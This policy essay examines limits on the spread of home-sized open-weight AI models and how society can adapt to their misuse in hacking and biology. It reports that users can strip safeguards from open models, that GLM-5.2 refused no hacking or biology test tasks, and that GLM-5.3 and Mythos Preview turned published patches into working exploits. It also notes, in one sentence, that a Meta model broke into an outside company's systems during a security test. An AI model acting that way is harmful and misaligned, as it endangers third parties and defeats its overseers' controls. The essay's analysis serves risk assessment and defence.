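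For home-sized models the delay is probably shorter, because Alibaba and Google have their own large models to use as teachers and other developers can download R1. Distillation is also hard to detect. If a busy but ordinary customer sends 200 requests a day, 130 accounts sending that many could collect as many examples in a month as DeepSeek used to train its small models. A company trying to stop this would have to distinguish that fairly small group of accounts from its real users.

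A government can go further and restrict access to the teacher model itself. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. A shutdown like this stops all distillation from the models, but it also stops customers from using them for anything else.

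### Testing and delay before release

The most effective time to intervene after a model has been trained is just before its developer publishes the weights. In August 2026 the US government had a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models, but it apparently left out open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks a campaign by NVIDIA and a group called the Little Tech Association was partly responsible. He argues that the exemption makes no sense, because there is at least as much reason to test a model if its weights will be published. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, version 1.2.

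Tests of an open model should measure what it can do without its safeguards, because users can strip them out. This is a better answer to the common objection that removable safeguards make testing pointless than MacCarthy's reply that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. That is a poor record for a hosted service, but it hardly matters whether a downloaded model refuses none of the tasks or 90% of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

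Mistakes are also harder to correct with downloadable models than with hosted ones. Suppose ten dangerous models come up for release over several years, and testers have a 95% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Since nobody can recall the published copies, a single miss can cancel the benefit of blocking the other nine.

It is easier to get a developer to delay releasing a model's weights than to withhold them permanently. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 without releasing its weights, which were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In the meantime, outsiders could test the model, but small developers could not yet run it themselves as a teacher for their own models. The two-month delay was short compared with the 6 to 12 months by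 which home models trail the frontier, but it did Z.ai little harm.

### China's export list

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government's attitude matters more than most governments'. In August 2026, Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, but had evidently not judged the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open releases bring Chinese companies users, investors and prestige, and they suit companies that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because it watches the platforms on which they would have to organize and because the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. The second reason doesn't apply to models that run on home computers. Webster finds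 it more plausible that a threat of cyberattacks on China would lead to restrictions.

Two months later, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) (Announcement No. 48). Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. Companies had to start registering exports of listed technology immediately, while the public had until 15 November to comment on the list.

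Under the draft described in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a large model needs an export licence if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on the main public tests when the company exports it. New open-weight releases are also covered, but they qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that companies would get this licence practically as soon as they applied (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

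Home-sized models are far below these limits. The dense 32-billion-parameter model used as an example for the compute thresholds has a sixtieth of the listed parameters and took about a fourteenth of the listed training compute to pretrain. The ministry also says that the controls don't cover lightweight versions running on users' own devices abroad. Other parts of the draft could still cover a small model. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the draft would restrict models trained on what China calls "important data", whatever their size, and ban the export of those trained on "core data". It would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws, so a small model built for hacking might need a licence that a general one wouldn't.

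DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. By 28 October the ministries had not published a final list. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear it can shut off open models, but isn't doing so. The draft gives Beijing a legal way to do it, by changing automatic licences to ordinary ones. To affect models that run on home computers, Beijing would also have to lower the limits far below those in the draft.

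### Download sites, servers and buyers

MacCarthy wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail a safety review, and argues that the ban could be enforced. Most people get a model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A banned model would still be available on the dark web, as stolen credit cards are, but ordinary users and businesses would avoid it. He compares the ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which reduce harm even though some people break them.

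The argument is strong for a model like GLM-5.3, which most people could run at a useful speed only on rented servers. For a home-sized model, the download site is the only place left to restrict access. The 19.5 GB file of Qwen3.8-27B takes 26 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second and fits on a cheap memory stick. Copies would keep circulating, as copies of the DeepNude app did. A ban on a small model therefore works best against careless or impulsive misuse and does little against someone patient enough to plan a biological attack.

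Foreign sites are another problem. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy accepts that places beyond the reach of American law are the real difficulty. He proposes cooperating with China and, to encourage this, requiring a safety review before any model can be sold in the United States.

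Export controls on American open models face the same difficulty. Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that the controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. This would end open access and do nothing about misuse inside the United States.

Developers can also forbid harmful uses in a licence. Sokhansanj doubts that courts would enforce such terms, because a licence usually rests on copyright, which may not cover numbers that a machine produced. In practice, companies enforce their terms by cutting off a user's access to their servers, which is impossible when the model runs on the user's computer.

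Governments have more power over what large organizations buy. Zhou describes the American response to Chinese open-weight models as technical defences, procurement bans and efforts to strengthen American open models, with no blanket ban. Procurement bans are easy to enforce because contractors have a lot to lose. But they protect organizations only from models they might otherwise use, and do nothing to stop someone from misusing a model on a home computer. Strengthening American open models would give that person more models to choose from.

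### Limits on home hardware and on research

A government that couldn't control model files might try to control the machines that run them. The simplest rule would limit the memory of new home devices, but people would keep using their old graphics cards, and better models would soon make up for the limit. If governments halved the memory, developers would need to fit the same capability into half as many parameters. That would take three and a half months at the densing law's pace, or about six months at the slower rate that the Qwen base models suggested.

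A stricter rule would require chips to run only approved models. Some processors already have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the device's owner can't alter. Sokhansanj notes that hardware and software limits still make these environments slow for running AI on home devices. Owners would also have to buy a phone, laptop or graphics card that checks every program for unapproved neural networks, and get permission before running a model they had adapted. The chip would have to distinguish a language model from a game or video editor, which can use much the same arithmetic.

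Plans for an international halt to advanced AI would mostly apply before models are released. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips, and restrict research that makes AI more capable or efficient. One gaming card is far below the cluster threshold, so home users could keep their machines and the models they already have. But developers could no longer train the dense 32-billion-parameter model, which takes seven times the permitted compute.

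The restrictions on research are needed to keep such a limit effective. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, developers could train an equally good model within the limit after about 13 months. The research restrictions are also the most intrusive part of the plan, because the same methods that make a medical model cheap enough for a clinic would also make a dangerous model small enough for a laptop. Someone would have to decide which papers on compression or training methods researchers may publish.

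The history of cryptography suggests that the spread of small models would be hard to limit. American officials tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but academics rediscovered the main ideas in the 1970s and published them. By the 1990s home computers could run the resulting programs, which spread over the internet despite export controls. AI research may be somewhat easier to restrict, because testing a new training method often takes a large computing cluster and the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

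### Is nonproliferation worth its price?

Limiting the spread of dangerous models can be worthwhile even if enforcement is imperfect. A few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, make most of the best models that run on home computers. If the two governments agreed that certain abilities are too dangerous to publish, they could control most of the supply without inspecting homes. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while they were far more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now.

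The two governments also have a common interest. China's commerce ministry justified its draft partly by warning that malicious-code technology might reach "non-state actors" and that this could harm humanity's common security. MacCarthy points out that the two countries already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

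Opponents reply that the number of possible suppliers will grow. At the rates used for the compute thresholds, training the dense 32-billion-parameter model from scratch costs about $8 million. If the cost fell sixfold a year, an equally capable model would cost about $220,000 two years later, which a small company in any country could afford. An agreement between two governments would then leave out too many suppliers. This would shorten the time that nonproliferation works, but it is a weaker reason not to try, since even a two-year delay might matter a great deal for biological weapons.

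They also fear that American restrictions would merely change whose models people use. Another Just Security article argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build frontier models and will adapt open ones. If American developers stopped publishing theirs, these groups would build on Chinese models instead. This is a good argument against the United States acting alone, but it is much weaker if China also restricts its models.

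The objection about power is harder to answer. Sokhansanj warns that a few large companies already shape what people can find, say and organize online. A local model frees its user from a provider that might raise prices, censor political subjects or end the service. A government order can also cut off access suddenly, as happened with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. A state that decides which models its citizens may run gains a great deal of control over them, and checking compliance on home computers would destroy the privacy that leads many people to use local models.

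Defenders also benefit from open models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this claim overstated. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for preserving a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

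Much of the disagreement arises because people have different harms in mind. Heavy restrictions are hard to justify for preventing fraud and ordinary hacking, because open models help defenders as well as attackers and a single successful attack does limited damage. Filtering training data and requiring tests before release impose so little burden that even a modest reduction in the risk of models helping with a pandemic pathogen would justify them. Controls on home devices are hard to defend in either case, because they burden everyone and a determined attacker could avoid them by keeping an old graphics card.

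### Sokhansanj's voluntary approach

Sokhansanj believes that regulation from above generally fails when AI runs locally, so he proposes voluntary measures for users and developers. One is an "ethical runtime environment", software around the model that users can configure or switch off. A therapist could block output that might hurt a vulnerable patient, a parent could set limits for a child, and a researcher studying a sensitive subject could keep a log. The software would also check whether anyone had tampered with the model.

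He would also leave the labelling of AI-generated content to voluntary standards, because compulsory labels are easy to remove and would expose people who need to stay anonymous. Developers who used such tools could receive a safe harbour, meaning protection from some legal liability. For rules in general, he borrows the political economist Elinor Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance, in which regulators, standards bodies, professions and open-source communities would each try out rules in their own area and copy what works elsewhere. He concedes that such a system takes considerable resources to coordinate, that industry may capture parts of it, and that bad actors can look for the weakest rules.

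These measures would mostly help people who already want to behave well, since a fraudster would switch the protective software off. The proposal most relevant to the spread of dangerous models is to monitor open-source projects, which publish their code, training examples and discussions as they go. Automated tools could search this material for signs of a dangerous project and alert the community or the hosting site. Sokhansanj insists that developers and users should run this system themselves, since they would resist outside surveillance. The system would miss anyone who works in private and uploads only the finished model. The site would then have to act before many people had copied the file.

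## If their spread cannot be limited, what reduces the harm?

Controls on training, release and downloads can delay a dangerous model. But if capability per parameter keeps rising, home computers will eventually run an equally capable one, and society has to make that capability less harmful before then. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She compares a permanent ban on some AI ability to nuclear inspections in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. But she also criticizes people who stop at showing that a ban would fail, since the danger would remain.

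Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, which makes the buffer end later, and evaluators can forecast a capability before any model has it, which makes the buffer start earlier. If a frontier model gains an ability in April and a home model gains it a year later, defenders have 12 months. A reliable forecast that January would give them 15 months.

The buffer can also end early if, as Toner warns may happen, somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. This is a realistic worry for small models, because their scores on terminal tasks can depend heavily on the software used to run them.

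### Three places to stop a fraud

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by the point at which they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after a success. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success, and each type of measure reduces one of these factors. None of them depends on controlling which models exist or who has them, so they also work against a model on somebody's laptop.

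One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write emails tailored to individual employees, hoping to get into a company's systems. The company can make attempts harder by keeping staff names and contact details off the internet. It can make success less likely by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and requiring a second employee's approval for access to sensitive files. If the criminal gets in, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen material less useful to a buyer.

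The same approach works for payment fraud. Suppose a fraudster targets 1,000 companies and takes $50,000 from 1% of them, for a total of $500,000. If hiding contact details halves the number of targets, requiring a second approver halves the success rate, and banks recover half the money, the loss falls to $62,500, even though each measure alone would only halve it.

The threat of punishment also discourages attempts, but it is weaker when attackers use a local model, which leaves no record with a provider. Investigators would have to rely on the emails and bank transfers, which still pass through other companies. Those companies can also use AI to stop attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

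### What defenders fixed with early access to Mythos

The first large test of an adaptation buffer has been in hacking. Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that organizations that maintain important software could use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, would join the first 50 or so. The company expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

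Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of them. That figure doesn't show how many flaws they fixed.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the Firefox 150 browser release fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Two releases earlier, work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

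Progress has been much slower in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic scans these projects itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers. The table combines the May figures quoted in Openwall (2026) with those from Anthropic's dashboard, updated in November (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
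| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived.

The backlog overstates the danger, because some reports are wrong or trivial. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

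VulnCheck, a security company, calls Project Glasswing a failure because Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. That comparison is unfair because Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 of the findings, and its dashboard for the same date shows 629 patches. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and found only part of it justified. Outsiders also can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects to this secrecy because the public has to take Anthropic's word for the results.

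VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly registered flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This might mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time, but we can't tell which from the count alone.

The shortage is mainly of people to check and repair the flaws. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies that repaired their own code were faster and used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI can write patches for volunteers too, but The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes that these patches can introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to review each patch. In August, Anthropic offered open-source projects $35 million in credits, partly to automate patching,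 according to The Next Web (2026).

Early access therefore helped most where one organization owned the code, employed people to fix it and could send updates directly to users. Mozilla has all three, but a volunteer whose code is used in thousands of other products may have none.

### How a fix can help an attacker

A patch protects only the people who install it. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out the flaw, and write an exploit for it.

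Turning a software fix into a working exploit used to require scarce experts, but AI models have now done it. In a study Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim, for instance on a link. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

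The effect on users depends on how quickly they update. Counting from the day a fix becomes public:

days exposed = days until the user installs the update − days until an attacker has an exploit

Suppose a browser updates itself after 7 days and a hospital system after 60.

| | Attacker needs 30 days | Attacker needs 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | not exposed | 5 days |
| Hospital system | 30 days | 58 days |

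Finding and fixing more flaws can therefore make users who are slow to update less safe, at least for a while, because every fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. The number of clues is rising quickly. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organizations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 is too large for a gaming card, so attackers who want to run it at a useful speed must rent servers for now. Software makers can use this time to find ways to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Measures such as a second proof of identity at login, safer default settings and detailed logs protect a network even when a patch comes late.

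Bodies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre already recommend these measures, and Anthropic considers them even more important now that models can find and exploit flaws quickly.

### DNA orders and disease surveillance

In biology, defenders can intervene in the physical steps needed to turn a written plan into a weapon. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that an attacker with an AI model's instructions still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls.

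Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks still apply when someone has removed a local model's refusals, because they take place at the supplier. But the American rules have been narrow and unstable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to screening requirements for DNA bought with federal research money, which left out privately funded buyers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise or replace the screening rules.

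Partial screening of DNA orders gives much less protection than it appears to, because a buyer who is refused can try another supplier. If 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and a buyer tries five at random, the chance of reaching at least one that doesn't screen is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A duty to report suspicious orders would help, since each refused order could lead to an investigation. Even universal screening would miss dangerous sequences that nobody has recognized and organisms that people obtain in other ways.

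If an attack succeeds, disease surveillance can limit the damage. When cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means responding when it is an eighth of the size. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and building factories that can quickly increase vaccine production. All of these would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if the AI threat turned out smaller than feared.

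Developing new drugs and building factories usually takes years, longer than the delay between frontier and home models, so an early start matters more in biology than in hacking. Toner thought in 2025 that this buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because developers' tests gave a clear enough warning. The laboratory trial with beginners later that year suggests there was still time to prepare.

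### Can defenders keep up?

Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation would keep eroding. Nuclear controls work because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known and competitors catch up within months. To keep a capability scarce, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on these restrictions would have little else to protect it.

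Their main historical example is software that finds flaws automatically. For years, such programs have searched for flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that Project Glasswing is not enough to protect them.

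Clem Delangue of Hugging Face also believes that open models help defenders, while Henry Papadatos objects in The Next Web that hospitals adapt more slowly than ransomware gangs. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an emergency and most hospitals don't. Delangue's argument applies to a hospital only if someone else adapts on its behalf. A browser maker can protect millions of users with one automatic update, and a cloud email provider can do the same with a better filter. But a hospital scanner can't be protected this way if every update requires a technician's visit and a safety check.

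As long as home models trail the frontier, defenders can use stronger models than attackers who run theirs on home computers. Toner thinks this works in some cases but isn't a complete strategy, since organizations still have to change how they operate.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weakest on politics. They admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at these things. If so, the buffer may pass unused, which would be a reason to keep some restrictions as well. Toner favours limited delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run.

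### Threats with no adequate defence

Responding faster does little to reduce some harms, such as those from fake nude images. The software that makes them already runs on home computers, and victims can't stop someone from using a photograph that is already public. Websites can remove copies and courts can punish offenders, but neither can undo the humiliation.

A highly contagious new pathogen would be far worse. Surveillance detects it only after people are ill, and even a very fast vaccine programme takes months. Masks and clean indoor air would help against almost any airborne disease, but only if governments had prepared them in advance. These measures could greatly reduce deaths, but a deliberate pandemic would still be intolerable.

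Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may become permanent if society leaves them unchecked even briefly. Trying to remedy such harms afterwards is of little use, so all the protection has to come from preventing attempts or making them fail. Filtering training data and delaying releases are most valuable against such threats, because defences can't make up for what those controls let through.

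Hacking is different because nearly every flaw can be fixed. The hard cases are devices whose makers no longer issue updates. Owners can disconnect or replace these devices, given enough money and time.

### What makes a buffer useful

A buffer has to last longer than the slowest defence it is meant to allow. Mozilla needed weeks to repair hundreds of flaws, but replacing old hospital equipment or building vaccine factories can take years. How long the buffer lasts also depends on where the attacker runs the model. Models on a home computer may not match Mythos Preview until 2027, but by the end of September 2026 the blogger jyn was already arguing that Glasswing's head start was nearly gone because of GLM 5.3-flash, a cheap open model. In jyn's view, the remaining difficulty was deploying the fixes.

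Warnings have often come late. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model became available to download. For GLM-5.3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the developer, Z.ai, planned to give selected security partners access for two weeks before publishing the weights. Giving partners access first was the right order, but patching a single serious flaw took two weeks on average.

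A warning also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said that AI was months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to report certain vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. But the flaws still have to be repaired, and volunteer maintainers can't reasonably be expected to work through thousands of reports unpaid.

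Governments could make the warning trigger specific duties. For example, when a frontier model passed a set level in hacking tests, they could give suppliers of critical software a fixed number of days to scan their products and deliver fixes, and pay for the same work in open-source projects and hospitals. In biology, a test of how much a model helps with laboratory work could trigger duties for DNA suppliers and health agencies. Under Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic chose who got access and when, and many of the power, water and healthcare organizations it selected had to wait until June.
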